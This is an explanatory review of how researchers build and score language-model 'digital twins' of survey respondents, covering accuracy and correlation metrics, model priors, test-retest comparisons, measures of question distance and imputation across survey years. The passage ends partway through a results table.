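# How well AI simulations of a person hold up on new topics, later dates and hypothetical questions

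## Simulating a person with a language model and scoring the result

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. If it receives a description of a person followed by a question, its continuation can be a guess at that person's answer. Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model prompted or trained to answer as one specific real person. Social scientists hope to try out surveys and experiments on digital twins before paying human participants, and start-ups already sell simulated respondents. In more ambitious proposals, a twin would negotiate, work or date on behalf of the person it simulates.

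All of these uses require the twin to be right about things its owner has not told it. Researchers therefore measure fidelity, which is how closely a simulation's answers match the real person's, on questions whose answers they withheld from the model. Several measures are common, and the same simulation can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

### How researchers build a simulation

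The most common method involves no training. The researcher puts what is known about the person into the prompt (the text the model responds to), adds a new question, and asks for the answer this person would give. The material about the person is the conditioning data, and the answer the model has to predict is the target.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up, used to simulate 1,052 American adults. Standing instructions tell the model that it is simulating a specific, real survey respondent and should answer exactly as this person would. The model then receives information about the person and up to four questions with their answer options, and must return one of the options word for word. The team ran the same questions with five kinds of information about the person: a few lines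 of demographic facts, a short self-description, answers to other survey questions, the transcript of a two-hour interview, and the transcript and survey answers together.

In two studies, giving the model much more material about a person helped only a little. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. When the team randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave their twins each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, and found that a summary a tenth as long did about equally well.

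Researchers also need to keep the target answer out of the conditioning data, because otherwise the model can copy it instead of predicting it. Park and colleagues withheld every question they were about to ask, withheld all items on a personality trait when predicting that trait, and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question.

The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights on examples of people's answers. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then had it predict other participants. It reached 75.2%, against 69.0% for the same model without the extra training. In Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), the language model reads only the question, not a description of the person. Each respondent is represented by a list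 of 50 numbers, which start out random and are adjusted in training to help reproduce the respondent's known answers. Another 50 numbers represent the survey year, and a small network combines the lists into a probability that this respondent agrees in that year.

Fine-tuning on other people's answers to the target question gives an advantage, but it isn't possible when nobody has answered the question yet. Comparisons between prompted and fine-tuned twins need to account for this.

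### The model prior and the individual

A model will answer a survey question even when it knows nothing about the respondent, and that answer is called the model prior. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) divides the prior into how people in general tend to respond and the model's own default habits. Conditioning data, which describe the respondent, then shift the answer towards that person, so every simulated answer is a mixture of the prior and the personal data. Peng and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms, with the base model as the prior belief and the personal data as the evidence that updates it.

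The only evidence that a model has simulated a particular person is a shift in its predictions from the prior towards that person. A model that predicts that a certain retired teacher disapproves of shoplifting will almost certainly be right, but it would have made the same correct prediction for her neighbour. A model can score many points from its prior alone, especially on questions where most people agree.

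A model's prior, meaning the answers it gives without personal data, is also hard to override. Peng and colleagues put all 500-odd of a person's answers in the prompt. On average, the resulting simulations differed from the same model with no personal data by 0.175 of the answer scale, and from the people they represented by 0.252. Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they supplied only demographic facts: the simulation matched a no-information simulation 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. When they supplied both interview and survey data, it matched the no-information simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. So detailed personal data can outweigh the prior, at least on some questions.

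To see what the rich data add, researchers run the same model on the same questions with only facts such as age, sex, race and political party. These facts give some information about the person, but thousands of others share them, so a twin that does no better than this demographics-only baseline has reproduced a type of person rather than the individual. In Park and colleagues' study, the baseline scored 60.4% on the General Social Survey, barely above the 59.3% from giving everybody the sample's most common answer.

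### Measures of fidelity

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which the simulation picks the same option as the person. It suits questions with a few distinct options, but it means little without a baseline such as random guessing, which scores 35% on those same survey questions.

Exact matching ignores that, on a numerical scale, 6 is a better guess than 1 when the real answer is 5. The usual alternative is to take the mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and real answers), divide it by the range of the scale, and subtract the result from one. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Random answers score even higher on this measure than under exact matching. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, random answers scored 0.629, the model without personal data 0.734, the demographics-only baseline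 0.746 and the full twins 0.748.

A simulation can score high without any information about individuals. In an invented example, four people rate three statements from 1 to 7, and the simulation gives each person the group's average.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters to me | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I enjoy my commute | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
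| I trust the local newspaper | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Half of the twelve predictions are exactly right and the other half are off by one, so the mean absolute error is 0.5. On a scale with a range of 6, that is an accuracy of 0.92. Yet the predictions don't show which people trust the newspaper more than others, and swapping Ana's predictions with Dev's would change nothing.

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Whether it reveals that a simulation predicts the same answers for everyone depends on the direction of the calculation. For each of the four people in the table, the correlation across questions is between 0.87 and 0.99, because the simulation correctly predicts that honesty ranks above commuting. The correlation across people for a single question is undefined, because the predictions do not vary, and Peng and colleagues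 count such cases as zero. The choice of direction is one reason published correlations differ so much. Park and colleagues correlate across questions within a person, while the average of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues report is across people within a question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls the first participant-profile correlation and the second item-level correlation.

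Correlation across people can also rise without the predictions getting any closer to each person's answers. Peng and colleagues imagine two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. With only demographic facts, the model might answer 3 for both. With the full data, it might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two in the right order but is still one point off each time. Something similar happened in one of their studies. The full data greatly improved how well the model ranked people, raising the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but only slightly improved its predictions of what each person would say, raising accuracy from 0.892 to 0.907.

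*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) uses a third check alongside accuracy and correlation, dividing the spread of the twins' answers to a question by the spread of the human answers. A ratio below one means the twins are too similar to each other. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the ratio was below one for 154 of 164 outcomes. This mostly makes predictions worse for unusual people. Di Cursi and colleagues had models use Facebook users' posts to fill in a personality questionnaire as those users. Predictions were better for users near the middle of each trait. For users with very low or very high scores, predictions often stayed close to the centre, and adding the posts did not consistently improve on the prior.

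Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtract the mean human answer to each question from both the real and the simulated answers, then correlate the results. The squared correlation, which gives the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for, was between 1.8% and 10.8% across four public datasets. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the simulations. The comparison slightly favors the average, which is calculated from other people's real answers to the same question, data the prompted models did not have. Still, it shows that 75% accuracy can be weak evidence that a simulation captures how one person differs from another.

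For yes-or-no answers, Kim and Lee use the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model assigned a higher chance of agreement to a randomly chosen real "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen real "disagree" answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two answers often come from different questions, so a model can score above chance just by predicting which statements are more popular. To measure this effect, Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' lists of numbers so that each prediction used the wrong person's list. The AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720, which means that more than half of the model's improvement over chance did not depend on who was answering.

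### Comparing the model with the person's own consistency

Test-retest agreement is the rate at which people give the same answer when asked a question again, typically after two weeks. For Park and colleagues' participants, it was 79.5% on the General Social Survey. An accuracy of 70% looks better against that figure than against 100%, so researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by test-retest agreement. The best-known number in the field is such a ratio. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work, reports that the agents replicated participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

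The division doesn't correct for the accuracy a method can get from common answers alone. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3%, which becomes about 75% when divided by 79.5%, even though this method uses no information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues recomputed the ratio for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' survey answers, and got 89.0% for the digital twins and 92.6% for the average answer.

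Individual gain is a stricter use of the same numbers. It is the accuracy above the demographics-only baseline, divided by the gap between that baseline and test-retest agreement:

individual gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (test-retest agreement − baseline)

With both interview and survey data, Park and colleagues' simulations reached 72.8%, for a score of (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 65%. With the interview alone, the score is 47%. A twin no better than its baseline scores zero, and one that the extra data make less accurate than the baseline scores below zero. Calculating the score requires a retest, though, and in many studies participants answer the questions only once. The score also becomes erratic when the baseline is already close to people's own consistency, because the denominator is then tiny.

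A predictor can score higher than a person's test-retest agreement, which is a subtler problem with both ratios. Suppose a man chooses between two answers, picking his usual one with probability 0.8 each time he is asked. He gives the usual answer twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the other answer twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so he agrees with himself 68% of the time. A predictor that always names his usual answer is right 80% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.80 / 0.68, or about 118%.

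A predictor that always gives a person's usual answer can match them more often than they match themselves on a retest, because the person's answers vary both times while the predictor's stays the same. On a two-option question where the person gives their usual answer with probability *p*, the predictor's advantage is *p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²], or (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). This is above zero unless the person is perfectly consistent or perfectly undecided. If every question in Park and colleagues' survey had two options and everyone were equally consistent, a retest agreement of 79.5% would correspond to a *p* of about 0.88, so the best possible accuracy would be about 88%. Many of the questions have more options, so this is only a rough estimate.

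Measurement noise also limits correlations. Even a perfect predictor cannot correlate with a noisy measurement by more than the square root of that measurement's reliability, a standard result stated in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to people. Ahn and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.612 in Twin-2K-500 after removing the question averages, so a perfect predictor could reach about 0.78. The limit is lower still if the model's own answers change from run to run, so *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) multiplies the measurement's reliability by the model's before taking the square root.

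Test-retest agreement can also overstate how well a person's answers can be predicted. The example assumes that the man decides afresh each time. If he remembers what he said a fortnight ago and repeats it, he will agree with himself more than 68% of the time, possibly more than 80%, but the best prediction of his first answer will be no more accurate than before. Test-retest agreement is therefore best treated as a reference point from the same people and the same questions, and an individual gain of 100% as a good result but not necessarily the limit.

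### Kinds of distance

Most of the figures so far come from a fairly easy case, in which the model predicts a person's answers to one survey from what that person said at about the same time. Targets can differ much more from the conditioning data. The question may be new, so that the model has seen nobody's answer to it. The subject may be new. For example, an interview about family and work may hold few clues to someone's views on data privacy. The target may also be a different kind of behaviour, such as how much of a real five dollars a person gives to a stranger, when the conditioning data include only what the person said.

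A question can also be distant in time from the data about the person. People change their minds, events intervene, and the model's prior goes out of date after its training cutoff (the date at which its training text ends). The question may also concern circumstances the person has never been in, such as what she would do after losing her job, or what she would come to believe after years of study and argument. Researchers can sometimes wait and compare the prediction with the ground truth, the person's real answer or behaviour. When no ground truth will ever exist, the only evidence is how simulations perform at distances where researchers can check them.

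## Measuring how far a question lies from what is known about a person

To test whether a simulation gets worse as questions move further from what is known about a person, researchers need to measure that distance, and the obvious measures give different results. Suppose a woman has told an interviewer that she sleeps badly, and the simulation must predict whether she often gets headaches. The two complaints share almost no wording, but people who have one often have the other. "I would trust a self-driving car" and "I would not trust a self-driving car" differ by a single word, but almost nobody agrees with both. Researchers have measured distance by the wording of the questions, the correlation between people's answers, the way a questionnaire groups its questions, and the share of the questionnaire the person has already answered.

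### Similarity of wording

Comparing wording is the easiest way to measure the distance between questions, because it needs no respondents. A sentence-embedding model turns each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar lists. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, pictured as arrows, and is close to 1 when the questions mean nearly the same thing. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) reviews the evidence that this similarity predicts how people answer. In one preregistered test, by Hommel and Arslan, a model predicted the correlations between people's answers to questions that were new to it. After an adjustment for sampling error, its predictions correlated 0.59 with the real correlations between single questions and 0.84 with those between whole scales.

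*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) proposed the semantic theory of survey response, which holds that the relations between survey answers follow largely from what the questions mean. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will give the same rating to "Tomorrow is Tuesday", and someone who likes working at a company will probably also say that she does not want to quit. A researcher could therefore predict how two answers will correlate before anyone fills in the survey.

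The team tested the theory on surveys of leadership and motivation at a financial company, a government research agency and the armed forces in Norway. Two algorithms for comparing texts explained 79%, 53% and 47% of the variation in how strongly pairs of questions correlated. In a fourth sample, of 5,332 business students who took a standard personality test, the same algorithms explained 0.4%. The team had expected a poor result because personality tests often use statements about varied behaviour that don't paraphrase each other. Yanitski and Westbury report that newer embedding models recover part of the structure of such tests.

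*Culture Blind Leadership Research*, another paper on the theory, applies the claim only to how answers relate to each other, not to how high anyone scores. One can work out from wording alone that a woman who likes her job probably doesn't plan to leave it, but not whether she likes her job.

Wording has several flaws as a measure of distance, and one is that it handles opposites badly. The algorithms that Arnulf and colleagues used rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, and modern embeddings have a related problem. In the 50-statement personality test that Yanitski and Westbury analysed, statements about the same trait that pointed in opposite directions had a similarity of 0.58, against 0.57 for statements about different traits. By this measure, the reverse of a question the person has already answered looks as distant as a question about something else, although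 it is one of the easiest to predict. Embeddings from such models also all resemble each other to some extent, so a similarity of 0.57 means little unless one knows what unrelated pairs score.

The result also depends on the text the algorithm learned meanings from. Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018), in *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, computed similarities from three bodies of text. Business journalism best explained answers to questions about leadership, press releases best explained answers about organisational results, and ordinary newspapers best explained answers about motivation. Comparing wording also misses links between questions that come from people's lives rather than their language. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in Japanese, in which insomnia and physical symptoms went together in people's answers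 but not in the wording, probably because they share bodily causes.

### Correlation between people's answers

A more direct measure is the correlation between answers to the known question and the target question in a sample of people who have answered both. A strong correlation, positive or negative, makes the target easy to predict, so questions worded in opposite directions still count as close. Questions about insomnia and headaches count as close to the extent that the two problems occur together in people's lives.

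The measure can only be calculated if some people have already answered the target question. Kim and Lee treat predicting answers to unasked questions as a separate task, on which their method performed only modestly. A correlation also describes only the sample it was calculated from, so answers that go together among American voters may not do so among Taiwanese voters.

A low correlation can also come from noise in people's answers rather than from distance. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) compares digital twins' answers with people's answers in Twin-2K-500, scoring each by how close it came. On average, people scored 0.817 against their own earlier answers, and the twins scored 0.757 against the people's answers. The twins also tended to do badly on questions that people answered inconsistently (the correlation across questions was 0.62). A researcher who ranks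 questions by how badly twins predict them will therefore mistake some noisy questions for distant ones, unless a retest shows how stable each answer is.

### Questions from the same module or factor

Survey designers arrange questions in modules, and psychologists sort them into factors, which are clusters of questions whose answers correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest. A researcher can classify a question as near if the model was given the person's answers to others in the same module or factor, and as far otherwise. This requires only the questionnaire's published key, but it doesn't measure degrees of distance.

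Whether a question falls outside the known factors matters more in some questionnaires than in others. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) compares how strongly answers correlate within and across factors in five questionnaires. The difference was largest in the World Values Survey and in RIASEC, an inventory of vocational interests. It was smallest in a scale for depression, anxiety and stress, whose three factors correlate with one another. A question from a new factor is therefore much further from the known answers in the first two questionnaires than in the third.

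Grouping questions by wording can also give different groups from the ones their designers intended. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) clusters questions by wording alone and compares the clusters with the designers' intended dimensions, using an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The index was 0.691 for RIASEC, 0.356 for a survey of US federal employees and 0.089 for a third questionnaire.

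Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that accuracy varied widely among target questions that all count as near by this measure. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's elections of January 2024. Three open-weight language models received five demographic facts about a person, the person's answers to 28 questions, and the overall distribution of answers in the population, and had to predict the person's answers to 14 target questions. For every target, the 28 questions included at least one "anchor", a question about another facet of the same subject.

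The best model was right 52.1% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scored 46.6%. A random forest, a statistical model trained on data from about 960 other respondents, including their answers to the target questions, scored 58.3%.

Averaged over the three language models, accuracy ranged from 67.2% on which party would best improve welfare to 23.3% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Ku and colleagues attribute most of this ordering to party loyalty, which determines many opinions but not others. An exact match is also harder on the independence question because it has eleven answer options, while the welfare question has five.

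The format can't fully explain this, though, because the random forest chose among the same eleven options and got 56.1% right. The language models had the person's answers on national identity and on how fast unification or independence should come, but didn't make good use of them. The random forest, which had learned from other Taiwanese respondents how these answers fit together, did. So a question's distance from the known answers depends partly on what the predictor already has to connect them.

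### The share of questions already answered

The simplest measure is the share of a questionnaire the person has completed. It can mislead because it doesn't account for what the answers are about. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, adding a person's memories of the COVID pandemic to a few demographic facts raised accuracy on a personality questionnaire only from 0.764 to 0.765. The share also doesn't show how many answers the person gave. Eighty per cent of a 22-question survey is 18 answers, while a quarter of a large household panel can be nearly 200.

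*Synthetic Personalities* gives the most detailed account of what happens as the share of known answers rises. Its twins represent 500 members of a long-running German household panel. Three open-weight models predicted 183 held-back answers, first from demographic facts alone, then with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of 728 other answers added. On average, the full set of answers raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over demographic facts alone, and correlation across people by 0.22. In the set-up with the highest correlation, it rose from 0.299 with demographic facts alone to 0.359, 0.468, 0.565 and 0.590 as answers were added. Averaged over all set-ups, the last quarter of the answers added less than 0.01 to the correlation. The team drew the 183 targets at random from the same ten subjects as the known answers, so most targets were probably closely related to known questions,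 and targets from a new subject would be a harder test.

Large amounts of personal data have helped less when the questions being predicted are less closely related to that data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of Twin-2K-500 in which twins given 500 of a person's own answers had an accuracy of 0.757, compared with 0.765 for twins given only demographic facts. The sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation, and Peng and colleagues also found that personal data affected correlation more than accuracy.

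### Why more data stops helping

Some of this levelling off follows from simple statistics. Suppose a predictor has a person's answers to *k* questions, all converted to a common scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Across people, any two of the known answers correlate ρ with each other, and each of them correlates *r* with the target. Since the known answers are interchangeable, the best linear prediction gives them equal weight, which makes it a multiple of their sum. The sum has variance *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ, and its covariance with the target is *kr*. The share of the target's variance that the prediction explains is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the sum:

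*k*²*r*² / (*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ) = *k*·*r*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)·ρ)

As *k* grows, the explained share approaches *r*²/ρ. The highest possible correlation between the prediction and the target is the square root of that share, so it approaches *r*/√ρ. The table gives this correlation for ρ = 0.4, first for known questions weakly related to the target and then for moderately related ones.

| Known answers | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
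|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Limit | 0.16 | 0.47 |

If all the known questions measure general trust in institutions, each with its own noise, averaging ten answers removes most of the noise, and averaging 500 gives a near-perfect measurement of the person's trust. But if that trust correlates only 0.16 with the target, measuring it more precisely can't improve the prediction any further.

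More varied questions raise the limit. If the known answers correlate only 0.1 with each other, 500 of them with *r* = 0.1 allow a correlation of 0.31 with the target, about twice the earlier limit. One close question can predict the target better than many distant ones. A single answer that correlates 0.6 with the target explains 36% of its variance, whereas 500 answers with *r* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4 explain 22%.

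The formula rests on assumptions that real questionnaires violate. It treats all known questions as equally related to each other and to the target. It also assumes that the correlations are the same for everyone and that the predictor has their exact values. A real predictor has to estimate them and will do worse. The formula covers only linear predictions, which no other method can beat when the answers follow a joint normal distribution. With real answers, a nonlinear model might do better by finding that two answers together imply something that neither implies alone.

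Using more than 500 answers per person, Peng and colleagues obtained an average correlation of 0.197, which is about what the formula allows for *r* = 0.12 and ρ = 0.4. Other pairs of values would give the same figure, so this shows only that their result is not surprising.

The German panel fits less well. With correlations like those in the table, nearly all the gain should come in the first few dozen answers, but the German twins improved most between 182 answers (a quarter of the total) and 546 (three quarters). I think the likely reason is that the panel's questions are far from interchangeable.

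The questions cover ten subjects, and only a few of them are close to any one target. Each additional quarter of the questions makes it more likely that the model sees one of those few. Putting the questions with the most varied answers first did no better than a random order, which suggests that a question's general informativeness matters little. The team did not test ordering the questions by relevance to each target.

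### Distance from the model's training data

The measures so far compare the target with one person's data. A question can also be near to or far from the model's training text, and the two distances can differ widely. When a survey's results are on the web, the training text may include the questions, the share of people who chose each answer, papers about which answers go together, and even the data file, with one row per respondent. A model could then do well on someone from whom it has only four answers. With a questionnaire that a company wrote last week for its own customers, the model may have hundreds of a customer's related answers but no training text about the questionnaire.

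Nearness to the training data improves the model prior and the model's grasp of how answers go together, but it doesn't reveal where a particular person stands unless the model has memorised that person's row. Ku and colleagues use "unseen" to mean that the target answers were absent from the prompt, but the Taiwanese survey is public. They also suspect that Qwen3.5's stronger Chinese-language training explains why it did better than Gemma3 (52.1% against 47.6%), a model of the same size that received the same 28 answers.

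Outsiders can rarely measure this distance, because most developers don't publish their training data. They have to rely on rough signs, such as whether a dataset is public, whether it appeared before the training cutoff, and how much other research covers the same subject.

### Language models against wording alone

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, ran an experiment in which both distances vary. They wanted to know whether language models infer anything about a person beyond what can be predicted from the similarity between questions, as the semantic theory of survey response would suggest.

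They used two surveys about transport. The first asks about acceptance of automated cars, and its data are public. They took 22 of its questions and 500 of its respondents. The second asks about light electric vehicles and is not available online. They took 21 of its questions and the 426 respondents who had answered all of them. For each person, they shuffled the questions, kept the first 20%, 50% or 80% of the answers and hid the rest, which left about 4, 11 or 18 known answers in the public survey.

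The team gave three language models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small) the known answers and told them to answer the remaining questions consistently with those answers. The two baselines worked without using a language model to reason about the person. They joined each hidden question to each possible answer in a sentence, embedded all the sentences, and picked the answer whose sentence lay closest to one of the person's known answers. One baseline used an older embedding model, SBERT, and the other Google's Gemini embeddings. The team scored the hidden answers with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

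On the public survey, all three language models beat both baselines at every share of known answers. On the unpublished survey, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a statistically reliable lead when 50% or 80% of the answers were known, GPT 5.6 Luna had one only at 50%, and Mistral 4 Small never had one. With 20% known, about four answers, none of the three reliably beat a method that only compares sentences.

With half the answers known, the baseline with Gemini embeddings reached a kappa of 0.413 on the public survey and 0.378 on the unpublished one. In a separate check of the instructions, on 100 respondents with half their answers known, the language models scored between 0.54 and 0.62. The SBERT baseline used only the single nearest known answer, and a variant that used the eleven nearest raised its kappa on the public survey from 0.336 to 0.415. The same change did almost nothing for the Gemini baseline,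 so simple wording similarity seems to level off at a little over 0.4 on these surveys.

More known answers helped, but the gains leveled off, as in the German panel. Every language model improved on both surveys when the share of known answers rose from 20% to 50%. Raising the share from 50% to 80% produced only one reliable gain, for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the unpublished survey.

The team also compared how answers to the questions vary together in the human data and in the completed data, using an index where 1 means the same pattern. On the public survey with 20% known, the language models scored 0.91 to 0.94 and the Gemini baseline scored 0.74. On the unpublished survey, the language models scored 0.87 to 0.91 and the Gemini baseline scored 0.95.

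Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that training data explain the contrast. The models' training text may include the public survey, and it almost certainly includes similar ones, because researchers have widely studied attitudes to automated cars. Light electric vehicles are a more specialised subject. With few known answers and nothing similar to draw on, the models may have relied on general word meanings, which are the only information the baselines use.

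The baselines' results support this to some extent. The baselines did about equally well on both surveys, so wording was about equally informative in both, and something else must have given the language models their larger lead on the public survey. It may not have been memorised data, because the surveys also differ in their respondents and structure. Eight of the 21 questions in the survey about light electric vehicles, for example, belong to none of its factors. With only two surveys, the explanation remains a plausible guess. An unpublished survey about automated cars would help to separate familiarity with the subject from familiarity with the data.

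### A bound with a term that needs the missing answers

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out in general when a rule that someone has learned in one setting will work in another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then has to serve a new one. Applied to simulations, the source is the set of questions with known answers, and the target set is the questions still to predict. For any rule that sorts cases into yes and no, they prove an upper limit on its error:

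target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ

A further term, which allows for the use of finite samples, shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence measures how much the source cases differ from the target cases, relative to the kind of rule in use. Any two such rules disagree with each other at some rate on the source cases and at some rate on the target cases. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires cases but no answers. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and the worse it does, the closer the two sets are.

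The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on the source and target questions. Suppose a rule is wrong on 20% of the known questions and half the divergence is 0.10. If λ is 0.05, the rule will be wrong on at most 35% of the target questions. If λ is 0.50, the limit is 80%, which is too high to be useful because random guessing on yes-or-no questions is wrong only half the time.

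Nobody can calculate λ without target answers, because it includes the best joint rule's error on the target. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule does well on both the source and the target. That is reasonable for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but it may not be for a person's opinions. A rule such as "she agrees with her party" could predict a woman's views on taxes, immigration and policing almost perfectly, yet be no help in predicting whether she would lend money to her brother. A classifier can detect that the two sets of questions look different, but not whether the rule behind her answers has changed, which could happen even if the questions look much the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that a meaningful bound has to reflect both the difference between the cases and the difference between the rules that produce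 their answers.

This helps to explain why similarity of wording is a limited measure of distance. It compares the questions, so it is at best a proxy for the divergence and gives no information about λ. The correlation between people's answers does give information about λ, because it uses other people's answers to the target question, but it can't be calculated when nobody has answered that question.

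The theorem applies to yes-or-no rules from a limited family and to random samples from each setting. A prompted language model is not such a rule, and the questions that one person happens to have answered are not a random sample. The bound is also an upper limit, so a simulation can do well on questions that look very different from the known ones. The bound gives no usable error figure for a digital twin, but it shows that the missing information is λ. Statistical guarantees based on a test set of answered questions fail for the same reason when the target questions follow a different rule. A few real answers to the target questions, from the same person or from similar people, would reveal more about λ than further analysis of the questions' text.

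## Skipped answers, missing years and unasked questions in one survey

Kim and Lee provide the most direct evidence of how much real answers to the target question help a model predict missing ones. They hid answers from the General Social Survey in three ways and trained the same model each time. In the first task, the model predicts answers that some people skipped, and it can learn from others who answered the same question that year. In the second, it sees no answers to the question from that year, but it does see answers from other years. In the third, the question is unasked, so the model sees no answers to it from any year. The model has roughly the same information about the respondent in all three tasks, but fewer of other people's answers to the target question in the second and none in the third.

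The 2026 version of the study covers 68,846 people and 3,699 questions from 33 rounds of the survey between 1972 and 2021. About two thirds of the questions are about opinions, a quarter are about behaviour, and the rest test knowledge. Gaps are normal in this survey, as 60% of the questions appeared in only one round. Kim and Lee reduced every question to yes or no, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as yes and neutral answers as no. They acknowledge that this makes the task easier than predicting how strongly someone agrees.

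### From a question, a person and a year to a probability

Alpaca-7B, a small open-weight language model from 2023, converts the question into 4,096 numbers, which a small trainable layer compresses to 50. Training doesn't change Alpaca-7B's weights.

The model learns a list of 50 numbers for each respondent and another 50 for each year. Respondents who answer alike end up with similar lists. Kim and Lee left out demographic facts, which had made little difference in a trial, but kept political ideology and party.

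The three lists form one vector of 150 numbers, *x*₀, which passes through three "cross layers". Each layer computes

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*₀ ⊙ (*W*ₗ*x*ₗ + *b*ₗ) + *x*ₗ

where *W*ₗ and *b*ₗ are learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first layer produces products of two of the original numbers, and each further layer allows one more factor. Kim and Lee give the example of a question about vaccine mandates. The answer may depend on a combination of three things: the question is about vaccines, the respondent is conservative, and there is a pandemic that year. A product of three numbers can represent that combination, whereas a simple sum would give conservatism the same effect on every question in every year.

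Three ordinary network layers then turn the result into the probability that this person agrees. To estimate what share of Americans agree, Kim and Lee average these probabilities, using the survey's weights to make the sample representative, and correct for a bias that the averaging introduces.

### Results on the three tasks

For each task, Kim and Lee divided the data into ten parts, trained the model on nine and predicted the tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every part. They divided the data by single answers in the first task, by combinations of a question and a year in the second, and by whole questions in the third.

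| | Skipped answers | Missing years | Unasked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for individual answers | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Accuracy for individual answers | 78.3% | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| Population shares predicted within 5 points | 91.9% | 73.6% | 17.5% |
| Population shares predicted within 10 points | 99.3% | 94.6% | 34.3% |

Removing a year barely changed the AUC for individual predictions but made the population estimates noticeably worse. The AUC measures only ranking, so it changes little if the model's predictions for everyone are a few points too high on one question, but the estimated share is then off by those few points.

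Answers to unasked questions were much harder to predict by every measure. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, guessing 50% every time would be within five points on 10% of questions and within ten points on 20%. The model did better than that, but not by enough to replace a poll. The predicted and real shares correlated 0.68, so the model could often distinguish a popular statement from an unpopular one without accurately estimating how popular either was.

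On skipped answers, the language model scored 0.868, only slightly better than matrix factorization (0.856), a method that also learns a list of numbers for each person and each question but reads no text. Matrix factorization's score fell to 0.807 on missing years, and it can't predict answers to unasked questions because it has no answers from which to learn those questions' numbers.

People don't skip questions at random, so Kim and Lee also simulated missing answers that depended on people's other answers or on their background. The AUC for skipped answers then fell to between 0.817 and 0.824. Predictions were also better for white respondents than for racial minorities, for strong partisans than for independents, and for graduates than for people who hadn't finished high school. Matrix factorization showed similar differences, which suggests that they don't come mainly from the language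 model's training text. Kim and Lee think some groups' answers may simply be less closely related to each other.

### Earlier and later years

For a missing year, the model may have to work backwards from later surveys (backcasting), fill a gap between two surveys (interpolation) or extend a series forwards (forecasting). The AUC was 0.842 for backcasting, 0.868 for interpolation and 0.852 for forecasting. The table groups these results by how far the missing year is from the nearest year in which the model had answers to the question.

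| Years to the nearest answers | Backcasting | Interpolation | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.845 |
| 2–3 | 0.843 | 0.865 | 0.863 |
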